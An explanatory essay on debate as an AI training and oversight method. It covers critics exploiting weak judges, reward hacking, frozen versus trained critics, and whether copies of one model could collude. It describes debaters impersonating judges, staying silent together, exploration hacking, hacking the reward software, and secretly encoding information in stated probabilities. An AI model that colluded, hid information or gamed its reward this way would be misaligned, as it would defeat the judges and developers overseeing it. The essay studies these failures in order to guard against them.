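The important quantity is the gap between the two acceptance rates, which falls from 40 points to 20. If a share p of the answers is right and the gap is J, right answers score (1 − p)J above the average. Judge accuracy can fall much further than this lead. If 90% of the answers are right, the same change in the judge lowers its accuracy from 86% to 36% but only halves the lead. The proposals can therefore improve steadily even when judge accuracy drops steeply.

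Work on noisy rewards supports the arithmetic. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a grader that makes random mistakes. It defines J as 1 minus the sum of the rate at which the grader rejects right answers and the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. This is the same gap, and if it is below zero, training favours wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) likewise finds that subtracting the group's average reward leaves a signal proportional to J. *Rate or Fate?* also covers algorithms that divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. With that division, the difference between right and wrong answers in the example would shrink from 0.87 to 0.50, or by 43% instead of half.

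Models can learn despite a good deal of random noise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the researchers corrupted the verdicts that a model received on tasks scored by unit tests. When the verifier rejected 5% of right answers and accepted 5% of wrong ones, the model's best average score was 0.892. When it rejected half the right answers instead of 5%, the score was almost the same, at 0.896. When it also accepted half the wrong answers, its verdict carried no information, and the best score was 0.781. Each setting used the same single seed, so small differences mean little.

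However, the critic targets whatever seems easiest to attack, which might be an unusual method or a skipped step in a correct solution. The proposer could respond by learning to write solutions that are hard to criticise, which may improve its presentation more than its mathematics.

Even when the critic's effect is random, learning slows down. In the middle row of the example, telling right answers from wrong ones takes about 3.5 times as many answers as in the top row. If the judge gives each answer a single yes or no, all eight receive the same verdict, and so teach the proposer nothing, about 16% of the time instead of 4%. (Averaging several votes for each answer, as Kenton and colleagues do, makes such ties less common.)

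A critic's exploit can also widen the gap when the judge starts out too lenient. In the additive model, the exploit subtracts e from the log-odds that the judge accepts a proposal, whether the proposal is right or wrong.

| Strength of the critic's exploit (e) | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| 1.1 | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| 3 | 31% | 5% | 26 points |
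| 6 | 2% | 0.2% | 2 points |

A little unfair pressure makes this judge a better source of reward, but too much makes it useless. The gap between the two acceptance rates is widest when they are equally far from 50%. On this account, a word limit works by keeping e moderate, so a longer limit may be safe with one judge and not with another. This would also fit the finding by Elasky and colleagues that when debate helped their judges, it was mostly by stopping them from accepting wrong answers. An untrained critic moves a lenient judge toward rejection, and training the critic can push the judge too far in that direction.

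Kenton and colleagues ran one experiment in which the proposer still learned from a badly misled judge. With the weakened judge, they told the proposer to give wrong answers and the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. The proposer soon stopped following its instruction and solved the problems correctly, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing them. The judge did worse than in debates with ordinary prompts, yet the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same. We would expect this if the judge still tended to score right answers above wrong ones despite the critic's lies.

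A gap of zero can't fully explain the collapse in their preliminary runs without a word limit, because it would stop the proposer from learning but wouldn't undo what it had already learned. The critic may have persuaded the judge to reject right answers more often than wrong ones, which would make J negative. Training the critic may also have harmed the proposer directly, because both use the same weights and the researchers warn that the two roles could interfere with each other's learning. Measuring the two acceptance rates separately throughout such a run would help distinguish these explanations.

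### Whether the critic's behaviour matters

Both research teams saw critics exploit the judge, but they disagree about how much it matters. Kenton and colleagues keep only the proposer's first answer, so they mostly don't care what the critic does as long as that answer is correct and aligned. They see the critic's advantage as partly intended, since it forces the proposer to give a solution convincing enough to survive a determined attack. Still, the critic's tricks did not inspire confidence, and Kenton and colleagues want to reduce the hacking in future work.

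Wells and colleagues accept that a developer who cares only about proposals might tolerate a judge that gets worse. But they say the judge hacking may well be their most important observation. They expect many debate designs to fail, and don't know whether fixing this problem would produce a robust design or just lead to subtler failures.

Differences between the experiments may explain some of the disagreement. Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model in the other study had nearly mastered its problems, which they think led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by limiting the length of its reasoning. Their own model had more mathematics left to learn. Wells and colleagues also gave their critic several times as much room to write. In both studies, a critic with plenty of room exploited the judge, but the proposer's accuracy kept rising in one and collapsed in the other. It is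 therefore risky to assume that proposals will stay accurate when the critic dominates.

Caring only about the first answer is reasonable as long as the judge accepts right answers clearly more often than wrong ones, but a developer can't tell from the rewards whether it does. If half the proposals are right, a judge that accepts 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones gives an average reward of 20%, and so does a judge that accepts 20% of each. The proposer can learn only from the first judge. On the open-ended tasks for which researchers want debate, nobody has a full set of correct answers to tell the two judges apart.

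A small set of questions with known answers, if they resemble the rest, would help developers find out whether the critic is a better classifier than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends a check of this kind before using debate as a source of reward. The critics in these experiments changed during training, so developers would have to keep repeating the check. The paper also recommends rewarding critics for objections that could be shown to be false, instead of for general disagreement. A judge can test little in a complaint that a solution is "not sufficient as a proof", but can use the problem to check a claim that letter 9 might already have been typed.

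## Whether the opponent has to be trained

Cancellation requires both debaters to find a shared exploit at about the same time. Self-play makes this more likely by training the critic alongside the proposer. Training only the proposer and freezing the critic would take less compute. A frozen critic still reads each new proposal, so it can object to a trick it has never seen. But it can't learn what sways this judge, so it never picks up an exploit that the proposer discovers during training.

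Making the game zero-sum also has no effect when the critic is frozen, because the critic's reward isn't used to train anything. If a frozen critic works as well as a trained one, debate helps mostly because the critic points out mistakes, and little because exploits cancel.

### Optimising each debater separately

Gould and colleagues, from the research group Arcadia Alignment, compared optimised and unoptimised critics without training any model. Their method, nested best-of-N, works as follows for each question:

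1. The proposer writes 50 solutions, and the critic writes 50 critiques of each.
2. The judge reads every solution with every critique and answers yes or no to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability the judge gives to "yes", as a share of its probability for the two words together.
3. For each solution, the researchers calculate the expected score if the critic draws m critiques and uses the one with the lowest score. This is the solution's value.
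4. They calculate how often the proposer would submit each solution if it drew n solutions and chose the one with the highest value.
5. Proposal accuracy is the total probability of submitting a correct solution.

Setting m = 1 leaves the critic unoptimised, and raising m makes the critic more damaging. The same pool of samples can be used for every n and m. If n solutions are drawn with replacement from N, the solution ranked kth from the bottom is the best of the draws with probability (k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

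Here is an invented tree with two answers and two critiques of each. The second critique of the wrong answer finds the error.

| | Score with no critic | Score after critique 1 | Score after critique 2 | Value, m = 1 | Value, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Wrong answer | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

With two draws, a critic gets the more damaging critique three quarters of the time, and a proposer submits the higher-valued answer equally often. Without a critic, the wrong answer scores higher, so optimising the proposer lowers its accuracy from 50% to 25%. With an unoptimised critic, the right answer has the higher value, so accuracy rises to 75%. Optimising the critic increases the right answer's lead from 0.10 to 0.20, but accuracy stays at 75%.

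This happens because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the solutions, so an optimised critic changes proposal accuracy only when it changes that ranking. If critique 2 of the wrong answer had scored 0.52, the wrong answer would have ranked first at m = 1 and second at m = 2, and optimising the critic would have raised accuracy from 25% to 75%. A false but very convincing objection to the right answer can instead move the wrong answer above it. In actual training, a larger lead also helps when the ranking stays the same, because it is easier to distinguish from noise in the rewards, but nested best-of-N can't measure that benefit.

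### A critic helps, but optimising it adds little

In the main experiment, the debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model. The 28 questions included programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The researchers picked questions that Sonnet had answered correctly in one to four of eight attempts.

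Without a critic, optimising the proposer raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles but caused reward hacking on the programming problems. Adding an unoptimised critic lowered the proposer's win rate and raised its accuracy on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no further difference on any of the three task sets. Gould and colleagues saw similar patterns with other debaters and judges, and on 30 randomly chosen questions that Sonnet answered correctly only some of the time.

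They also checked whether debate helped only because it added text. On the programming problems and puzzles, debate beat a lone proposer given enough extra thinking tokens to match the debate's length. On the Lean proofs, the extra thinking helped more than debate did.

Lean was also the only task set where a rebuttal from the proposer lowered accuracy while the win rate rose. On the other two, a rebuttal raised accuracy. One possible reason is that a proof can fail over details such as whether a lemma exists in the library under the name the proposer used. The judge can't run the proof, and the prompt forbade the proposer to concede, so the rebuttal may have let the proposer make claims the judge couldn't check. That would be a one-sided exploit for the proposer, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

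The margins of error are too wide to rule out a modest benefit from optimising the critic. On the programming problems with rebuttals, an optimised critic seemed to help slightly once the proposer was also strongly optimised, but the 95% confidence intervals included zero effect. Stronger selection makes the estimates noisier because each solution's value then depends on very few critiques. With ten draws from a pool of 50, the five most damaging critiques carry 65% of the weight. Weaker selection is less noisy but rarely changes the ranking of the solutions. Gould and colleagues say their results don't settle whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

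The averages also combine questions with different results. Optimising the critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, where stronger critics were better at working out counterexamples. It hurt on one, where even the strongest critic couldn't find a counterexample to a wrong solution.

It helped, for example, on a problem about a random walk that starts at the centre of a tree with N arms of length M. The program must find the expected number of steps to visit every vertex. The proposer guessed a formula that matched a sample answer. One critique covered several small cases, contained an arithmetic mistake and reported that the formula kept matching, and the judge scored the solution 0.59. The score fell to zero with a stronger critique, which claimed that the answer for two arms of length 1 should be 4, while the formula gives 6.

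The formula is wrong for that case, but the critique also gives the wrong number. The correct answer is 5, because the walk reaches one leaf in a single step and then needs four more on average to reach the other. Selecting critiques by the judge's score had favoured a confident counterexample with an incorrect number. This did no harm here because the solution was also wrong, but the same selection could favour a false counterexample to a correct solution.

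In a follow-up analysis in the comments on their post, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques had a large effect. Using the same number of critiques to find the most damaging one had a minimal effect, except on the programming problems with rebuttals. The unoptimised critic in the main experiment already benefits from averaging, because a solution's value at m = 1 is its mean score over all 50 critiques. A frozen critic in training would usually supply far fewer critiques per solution, so the rewards would be noisier even if they were right on average.

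### Frozen critics in actual training

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind came to the opposite conclusion, that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. In their preliminary training runs, frozen critics accessed through an API did no better than the single-player baseline, and sometimes worse. This evidence comes from real weight updates, which best-of-N can only approximate, but they report no numbers for these runs, so readers can't tell how large or consistent the difference was.

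*RLAC* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained critic with a frozen one in more detail. In its experiments, a model is trained to write programs and short biographies. The critic names one test case or fact that it predicts the model got wrong, and an external validator checks it. If the validator confirms the error, the critic earns 1 and the writing model 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

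On programming, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The frozen critic kept proposing small variations on earlier tests, and the writing model learned to avoid them by simplifying or shortening its programs instead of fixing the bugs. The drop does not seem to be due to the programs having fewer bugs, because the trained critic kept finding bugs in programs that were, if anything, slightly better.

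The effect on the programs themselves was small. The model started at 91.5% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and reached 92.1% with the frozen critic, a gain of one problem, and 93.3% with the trained one, a gain of three.

The biographies show why a single score can mislead.

| | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
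| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |

The model with the frozen critic had a slightly higher share of correct facts, partly because it wrote less. The model with the trained critic wrote more correct facts than it had before training. Wu and colleagues prefer the second result, though a user who mainly wants to avoid errors might prefer the first.

These experiments suggest that an opponent that keeps learning finds more real mistakes. They can't show that its exploits cancel the other side's, because the critic gets no reward for a false accusation that the validator rejects. In the additive model, training this critic raises d, the advantage in evidence, but the exploit terms don't enter the game. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, slightly below its starting value,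 so even a critic that adapts needs some reliable source of verdicts to be useful.

### Why the results might disagree

Gould and colleagues may disagree with the DeepMind team because the two groups applied different amounts of optimisation. Best-of-20 sampling can make an output at most 20 times as likely, so a trick that starts in one solution in a thousand can reach at most 2% of them. Training has no such limit, and in the single-player baseline of Kenton and colleagues, almost all solutions contained impersonation of the judge or critic by 60% of the way through training.

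Gould and colleagues argue that their optimisation is strong enough to be informative, since it raised win rates by more than 20 points and sometimes produced reward hacking. But this mainly shows that the proposer can exploit a judge who has no critic to help. With a critic present, accuracy had only begun to fall in some cases. They suggest that optimising the critic may start to help only once the proposer can exploit the judge despite an unoptimised critic. If so, a frozen critic delays reward hacking, and the opponent's ability to adapt matters later in training, as we would expect from the cancellation argument.

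Best-of-N also selects separately for each question, so nothing carries over from one question to the next. In training, a trick that earns a little extra reward on every question is reinforced by all of them. Kenton and colleagues found signs that such tricks generalize easily to new questions. Training on only a fifth of their problems hurt performance on held-out problems much more when the reward came from the true answers than when it came from the judge. Their explanation is that a judge's errors may be much the same on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one.

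A general-purpose trick by the critic could go undetected in nested best-of-N. If harsh language lowers every solution's score by the same amount, the ranking and the measured accuracy don't change. The null result would then be weak evidence about cancellation, because the exploits that most need an adapting opponent either never develop or don't show up in the measurement.

The lack of hidden reasoning is a less convincing explanation for the null result. Sonnet had its reasoning turned off to save money, so critics often listed and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one, which probably made the judge distrust the real one too. The debaters in DeepMind's main runs could think privately first. But private reasoning should make an ordinary critic better, which leaves less room for optimisation to improve it. Selecting among many critiques can also partly replace reasoning,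 by keeping the attempt that happened to work, so optimisation should have helped more when reasoning was off. The missing reasoning explains the null result only where critics so rarely found a valid counterexample that there was none to select. A critic that could reason might then benefit from optimisation through better evidence, which again isn't cancellation.

The tasks and models differed as well. A critic of a program can often give the judge a specific input to check, so an untrained critic may already be useful. The critic's ability relative to the judge's may matter even more, since Elasky and colleagues linked it to whether debate helps. Sonnet was stronger than its judges, while DeepMind's trained model started slightly below its judge at solving the problems. If the frozen critics in those preliminary runs were also no better than the judge, they would have had little to add,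 and training may have helped by making the critic more knowledgeable. In that case, the opponent would need to be capable but might not need to keep changing.

### An experiment that could separate them

The missing experiment would train proposers on the same tasks with no critic, a frozen critic, or a critic that trains alongside them, with the same learning rate and number of proposer updates in each case. It should run until the proposer with the frozen critic has clearly begun to exploit the judge, or has trained well past the point where the proposer with no critic began to. It would also help to freeze a copy of the trained critic halfway through. If that copy prevents exploits as well as the critic that keeps training, a capable opponent is enough. If it prevents them at first but later fails, the opponent has to keep adapting.

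Even a clear win for the trained critic wouldn't show that exploits cancel, because the critic might have learned to find more errors. To isolate cancellation, the researchers could plant an exploit. The software that calculates the reward would add 4 to the log-odds of any debater who used a certain meaningless phrase. The phrase would help both sides equally, take up almost no space and not affect how the judge reads the evidence, so cancellation would depend only on whether both debaters discovered it.

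With the judge from the earlier single-player example, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers falls from 46 points to about 4 once the proposer uses the phrase in every solution. A trained critic can restore the gap by learning to use the phrase too, but a frozen critic that has never used it can't. The delay before the trained critic learns to use the phrase would measure how much the timing matters.

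A frozen critic prompted to use the phrase is a useful control. It would make the judge too harsh at first, but it should restore the full gap as soon as the proposer has adopted the phrase. If it does, cancelling an exploit requires a trained opponent only when the designers don't know about the exploit in advance. If the trained critic fails to restore the gap even here, where both debaters can use the exploit equally well, there is little reason to rely on cancellation for exploits that are harder to find and favor one debater.

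## Whether copies of one model can collude against the judge

Exploits can cancel only if both debaters are trying to win. In self-play the opponent is a copy of the same model, and the two copies might instead tacitly collude, holding back attacks on each other without any explicit agreement. Neither copy would then report the other's mistakes or judge exploits, and self-play win rates would still look normal.

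### Why a pact of silence has nothing to offer

Suppose each debater makes some mistakes that the other could point out. If neither does, each wins half of their debates. If only one does, that debater wins 70%. The table gives the first debater's win rate.

| | Second debater stays silent | Second debater speaks up |
|---|---|---|
| First debater stays silent | 50% | 30% |
| First debater speaks up | 70% | 50% |

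Speaking up raises a debater's win rate by 20 percentage points, whatever the other debater does. If both keep the pact, each wins 50% of the time, the same as if both speak up. The two win rates always add up to 100%, so no pair of strategies can make both debaters better off than another pair.

Debaters can't sustain a pact by threatening to retaliate, as players in other repeated games often can. Suppose one debater breaks the pact and the other responds by speaking up in every later debate. The first still wins 50% of those debates, as it would have under the pact, and keeps what it gained from the betrayal. The other can't punish it more harshly, because in a zero-sum game a player hurts its opponent most by playing as well as it can for itself. Taking turns to win doesn't help either, since 100 debates produce 100 wins however the debaters share them. Irving and colleagues argue more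 generally that debaters who remember earlier debates have no reason to change how they play, since they do at least as well by treating each debate separately.

Copies of one model have another possible route to cooperation. A debater might reason that its opponent is the same model and will choose as it does, so that the real choice is between two silent debaters and two outspoken ones. In many games this reasoning favours cooperation, but here both options give 50%. (A debater that reasons this way is indifferent, so a slight preference for short speeches could still tip it toward silence.)

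This assumes that the debaters agree on what would happen. Two opponents could both welcome a confusing digression if each expected to benefit from it. Copies should rarely disagree in this way because they start with the same beliefs, but private reasoning may lead them to different conclusions.

### What shared weights change

In self-play, the two debaters share their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Whether the model learns to try to win as each debater depends on how the training algorithm assigns credit. Shared weights therefore don't necessarily undermine the argument, even though a model that receives both debaters' rewards has no obvious incentive to make either one win.

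Let R(a, b) be the proposer's average reward when the proposer uses weights a and the critic uses weights b. The critic's average reward is 1 − R(a, b). In self-play, a and b are the same weights, θ, but naming them separately makes it possible to track each role's contribution. Let R₁ be the rate at which R changes with a, and R₂ the rate at which it changes with b, both measured at a = b = θ.

Adjusting θ changes both seats at once. The proposer's reward then changes at the rate R₁ + R₂ and the critic's at the rate −R₁ − R₂, so the total changes at the rate

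(R₁ + R₂) + (−R₁ − R₂) = 0.

An algorithm that maximised the total would have nothing to learn from, so it would teach the model neither to collude nor to compete. Debate training instead updates each seat on its own reward and holds the other seat fixed. The proposer's seat contributes R₁ and the critic's contributes −R₂, so the update follows

R₁ − R₂,

which usually isn't zero. This leaves out the effect of the proposer's behaviour on the critic's reward, and the effect of the critic's behaviour on the proposer's. Those are the terms that could have taught one seat to do the other a favour.

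In the silence example, suppose the model speaks up with probability p and its opponent with probability p′. The model wins with probability 0.5 + 0.2(p − p′). Against its own copy, p′ equals p, so the model wins 50% of the time for every p. But if p′ is held fixed, raising p by 0.1 raises the win rate by 2 points, so training makes the model speak up more often. The copy changes too, so the measured win rate stays at 50% while the pact disappears.

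The same structure appears in any symmetric zero-sum game. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) defines such a game by the rule φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v), where φ is agent v's score against agent w, so every agent scores zero against its own copy. But in the standard description of self-play in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), learning depends on how each available move would do against the current strategy. A program that always plays rock ties every game against its copy, but self-play still pushes it toward paper.

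Kenton and colleagues implement the separate updates by picking one turn of the debate at random, sampling several versions of it, and updating the model on that turn alone, with the earlier turns as fixed context. Irving and colleagues wanted a similar restriction for a design in which each debater can read the other's internal activations, which would make intentional lies easy to discover. Training would treat the activations as constants, so that one debater couldn't learn to shape its activations to manipulate the other.

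A careless implementation can lose the competitive signal. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) considers an algorithm that scores a single output for both players, with reward r for one and −r for the other, and normalises the scores together. The two updates cancel exactly, so the model learns nothing about the game. Debate training normally avoids this problem because proposers and critics write different texts.

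Even a correct update only teaches the model to beat its current copy, which doesn't guarantee that it reaches an equilibrium. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably converges in zero-sum games where the players can see everything, but it may cycle when some information is hidden, as it is when debaters reason privately. Irving and colleagues describe one possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, they forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one of them wins for a while by lying again. The losing debater would have a strong incentive to relearn how to expose lies, so this isn't collusion, though an observer who saw lies go unchallenged might suspect it. Training against a pool of older opponents sometimes prevents such cycles.

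### Rewards that don't add up to a constant

The argument against collusion fails if the debaters can increase the total reward. Designers might accidentally make this possible if they try to encourage clearer debates by giving both sides nothing when a debate ends inconclusively. Suppose one debater notices a fatal flaw in its opponent's case that is hard to explain. If it says nothing, each side wins half the time. If it raises the flaw, it wins 48% of the time and loses 42%, and the other 10% of debates end inconclusively because the judge is confused.

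| If the judge is confused | Reward for raising the flaw | Opponent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side gets half | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Both sides get nothing | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

The debater raises the flaw under the first rule, but under the second it does better by staying silent, which gets it 0.50. This doesn't depend on a promise from its opponent, and training on separate rewards would teach it to stay silent.

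Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both act honestly. This is risky too, because the designers have no independent test of honesty, so the debaters could collect the reward by telling lies that are consistent with each other.

Draws can create a weaker temptation to collude. Suppose the judge declares a draw whenever neither debater exposes a mistake, and each debater gets 0.6 for a draw. If only one debater speaks up, it still gets 0.7 and its opponent gets 0.3. If both speak up, they get 0.5 each. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, because both debaters do better if they both stay silent than if they both speak up, but each is tempted to betray the other. Retaliation is now a real threat, since a debater who breaks the pact gains 0.1 once and then loses 0.1 in every later debate. A debater who expects its copy to choose as it does would also prefer silence,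 and so would an algorithm that maximised the total reward.

When each seat is updated on its own reward, speaking up still earns more than staying silent, by 0.1 against a silent opponent and by 0.2 against one that speaks up. Ordinary self-play should therefore work against this pact as long as the debaters can't remember earlier debates. If a draw pays each side exactly 0.5, the total reward is constant and the debaters have no incentive to collude. Kenton and colleagues got disappointing results when they tried allowing draws, but this isn't evidence of collusion, since a critic that settles for a draw may put less pressure on the proposer.

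The main runs in that study weren't exactly constant-sum either, because debaters were penalized for bad formatting and for overlong critiques and rebuttals. These penalties seem mostly harmless, because each debater can avoid its own without the other's help. They could still discourage a good objection that takes too many words. If the objection would shift 5% of the judge's votes to the critic but add 0.06 in penalties, the critic scores higher by leaving it out. If a complicated objection also forces the proposer into an overlong rebuttal, both debaters avoid penalties by keeping the argument simple.

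Irving and colleagues imagine a more drastic possibility, in which a debater hacks the software running the debate and changes the rewards so that both sides win forever. They suggest that the opponent could win by reporting the attempt. But the opponent would also win if the hack succeeded, so its incentive to report the hack is much weaker than its incentive to report an ordinary lie.

### A pact that no debater tries to break

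Training can reinforce only behaviour that a model tries. Suppose the model in the silence example speaks up once in 100,000 opportunities. Over 10,000 opportunities, it has about a 90% chance of never speaking up. If it does speak up once and wins, the win is little evidence that speaking up helps, because a silent debater would have won half the time anyway. When a neural network represents probabilities in the usual way, the average update toward speaking up is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of speaking up. That makes the update about 25,000 times smaller here than when p is one half.

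An ordinary model is unlikely to start out so reluctant. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, critics conceded less over training, which is the opposite of what would happen if they were learning to collude. The more worrying case is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a rewarding strategy so that training won't reinforce it.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, treat collusion between debaters as a central problem. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The argument requires debate training to have come close to the best equilibrium of the game, not just to have stopped improving. They therefore ask for an exploration guarantee,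 meaning evidence that the debaters aren't missing out on much reward by leaving strategies untried. A debater that could win by exposing a flaw but keeps quiet would fail this condition, whatever its reason.

One proposed test is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If both had been colluding by staying silent, the second debater could learn to speak up, and the frozen one's win rate would fall from 50% to 30%. If the win rate hardly changes, the frozen debater probably wasn't relying on the other's silence. However, the second debater might also avoid exploring, in which case the extra training would find nothing.

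Another proposal avoids this by using a model that the developers already trust. They would apply best-of-N sampling to it to estimate how much reward a debater should be able to find. If the best of 100 critiques from a weaker, trusted model won 65% of debates and the debater's own critiques won 50%, the debater would clearly be missing critiques that earn more reward. The test can't detect strategies that the trusted model couldn't find. It could also mistake a debater's restraint for collusion, since the trusted model's critiques might win by exploiting the judge. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that exploration guarantees are much more useful when developers are confident in the reward.

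They say they don't know how to get a robust guarantee, and call this a major gap in their argument. Their other ideas include training a model to predict the returns from further exploration, and they strongly expect that new methods for examining models' internals will be necessary. They describe their view that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching the right equilibrium as "mostly a hunch."

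Buhl and colleagues also consider collusion that involves the judge. In their setup, a model simulates human judges, and it might deliberately misreport what those people would decide, perhaps to help the debaters. The zero-sum rule does not prevent this, because it governs only how the debaters split the reward. They suggest testing whether the judge is capable of such deception, but are unsure that this would work for very capable judges.

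So far there is little direct evidence about collusion in trained debaters. In a 2026 self-play study of debaters that deliberately underperformed, Brown, Kirch and colleagues considered and rejected collusion as an explanation for the debaters' slow recovery.

### Copies that miss the same mistakes

Two copies can also let a mistake pass because neither notices it. Suppose the proposer gets 20% of problems wrong. An unrelated critic of similar skill overlooks 30% of those mistakes, while a copy of the proposer overlooks 70%, because whatever misled the proposer tends to mislead its copy too. The unrelated critic then misses a mistake on 6% of all problems, and the copy on 14%. The transcripts would look much like those of copies that had agreed to stay silent, even though neither copy has a motive to hide anything.

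The tests for exploration hacking would probably not detect this. If neither copy can find the mistake, more training may not help the critic to exploit it, so the proposer's win rate stays where it was. A trusted model with similar training might have the same blind spot. (Obfuscated arguments differ in that the debaters at least know a flaw exists.)

One way to distinguish a shared blind spot from collusion is to ask the model, outside the debate, whether the solution is correct. A critic that recognises a wrong solution when asked directly but doesn't attack it in debate is withholding criticism. The test is feasible where the answers are known, since Kenton and colleagues could train their model to classify solutions. It is less reliable for a model that might also hide its ability during the test.

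Using a different model as the critic should reduce shared mistakes. But Irving and colleagues wanted debaters of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger one might tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute, and self-play is the easiest way to match them. According to Kenton and colleagues, giving the proposer and critic separate weights would double the memory needed for the models. If both started from the same model, they would still have the same blind spots at first. The judge may share them too. In their study, the judge and debaters had similar architectures and training data, so the judge could easily miss a mistake that both debaters missed.

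### Debaters with aims beyond the reward

A zero-sum reward makes the debaters opponents only if winning is all they care about. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, model a debater that has a hidden objective as well as the objective of winning. Applied to two debaters who share the hidden objective, the idea works as follows. Let s measure how well the debate serves that objective, and let λ be its importance relative to the reward. The debaters then value the outcome at r + λs and 1 − r + λs, which add up to

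1 + 2λs.

Both debaters can gain by raising s. In the silence example, staying silent lowers a debater's win rate by 20 percentage points, so it would keep the pact if its silence added more than 0.2 to λs.

The training algorithm uses only the reward, not the model's hidden objective, so it discourages any behaviour that loses debates, provided the model sometimes tries the alternative. Kenton and colleagues came close to testing this when they told both debaters to mislead the judge. Whenever the proposer obeyed, both debaters were on the same side, and early in training the critic often missed blatant errors or conceded to plainly flawed mathematics. The debaters were no longer on the same side once the proposer stopped obeying. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a fairly mild test because the misbehaviour came from a prompt, and they leave learned misbehaviour for future work.

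In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues distinguish two uses of debate by the risk of collusion. Debate training begins with models that are not misaligned enough to collude, and it aims to rule out collusion "locally", by making it unrewarding for these models to start colluding. A developer might instead use debate to monitor models that could already be misaligned. Those models "could easily collude" to fool the judge, because they have not been trained not to. The researchers therefore recommend training models through debate first, then occasionally running full debates after deployment to catch bad behaviour.

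Models already disposed to collude might not need to communicate to do so. Buhl and colleagues worry that isolated runs of one system could coordinate just by predicting one another's actions. The same reasoning that left copies indifferent in the zero-sum game would lead them to cooperate if they shared another aim.

Training does not select against a hidden objective that doesn't reduce reward, and Holland and colleagues show that debate can allow one. In the protocol they analyse, one debater works through a long computation and states, at each step, the probability that the next bit is 1. The opponent can challenge any of these probabilities, and the verifier then checks it by sampling. Sampling is imprecise, so the verifier accepts errors of up to 1/(4d), where d is about 150 times a measure of how sensitive the computation is to such errors. If that measure is 1, the tolerance is 1/600,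 so a debater could state 0.501 when the true probability is 0.500.

The debater can encode information about something unrelated to the question by shading many of its numbers slightly up or down. Each step reveals very little information, and halving the shading cuts that amount to about a quarter, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps. The verdict remains correct, and an opponent that wanted only to win would have no reason to object, because the verifier would probably accept the disputed number and rule against the challenge.

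These results are theoretical and don't show that any trained debater does this. As a partial defence, Holland and colleagues have the opponent also check for discrepancies that persist across several rounds. This limits consistent shading and gives the verifier more work, but it doesn't stop the debater from conveying hidden information in other ways.

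## How both debaters can drift toward a style the judge rewards

Style drift happens when both debaters try their hardest to win. If the judge favours a confident tone, each debater gains by sounding a little more confident than its opponent. Over training, both move toward a style that the judge rewards whether or not the content is true, and neither ends up ahead. Collusion, in which debaters hold back, would help here, because two debaters who agreed to write plainly would each win as often as before.

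### A contest in emphasis

Let s measure how emphatic a debater's style is, with 0 for plain writing. Suppose that debaters A and B are otherwise evenly matched, and that the difference between their styles adds b(s_A − s_B) to the log-odds that the judge sides with A. Suppose also that a style of s costs the debater ks²/2 in reward. The cost stands for whatever holds the style back, such as a penalty for long speeches or for moving too far from the starting model. A's reward is then

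σ(b(s_A − s_B)) − ks_A²/2.

When the styles are equal, each debater wins half the time, and the slope of σ at that point is ¼. A little more emphasis therefore raises A's chance of winning at the rate b/4 and its cost at the rate ks. The same is true for B, so self-play pushes both styles up until the two rates match, at

s = b/(4k).

With b = 2 and k = 0.5, both debaters settle at s = 1. A debater that went back to plain writing would win only 12% of the time, so neither has a reason to switch. If the penalty for style is weaker, with k = 0.1, the formula gives s = 5. Small training steps still lead there, but each debater's penalty is then 1.25, which is more than a win is worth. Either debater would do better to write plainly and lose nearly every debate, so s = 5 is not a true equilibrium. With noisy training, the styles might swing up and down instead of settling.

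As always in self-play, the win rate stays at 50%, so a plot of the judge's verdicts shows a flat line while the model learns the style. (If explicit penalties are what restrain the style, a separate plot of those would rise.)

A model that trains alone eventually gains little from extra style, because the judge already accepts most of its answers. In the logistic model, the benefit of a little extra style is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance of acceptance, so the benefit at P = 94% is less than a quarter of the benefit at 50%. In debate, the opponent's style rises too, which keeps P near 50% and the benefit near its maximum. For example, if b = 2, k = 0.1 and the judge accepts half of all plainly written answers, style rises to about 1.3 when the model trains alone and to 5 in debate. With k = 0.5, it rises to about 0.7 alone and 1 in debate.

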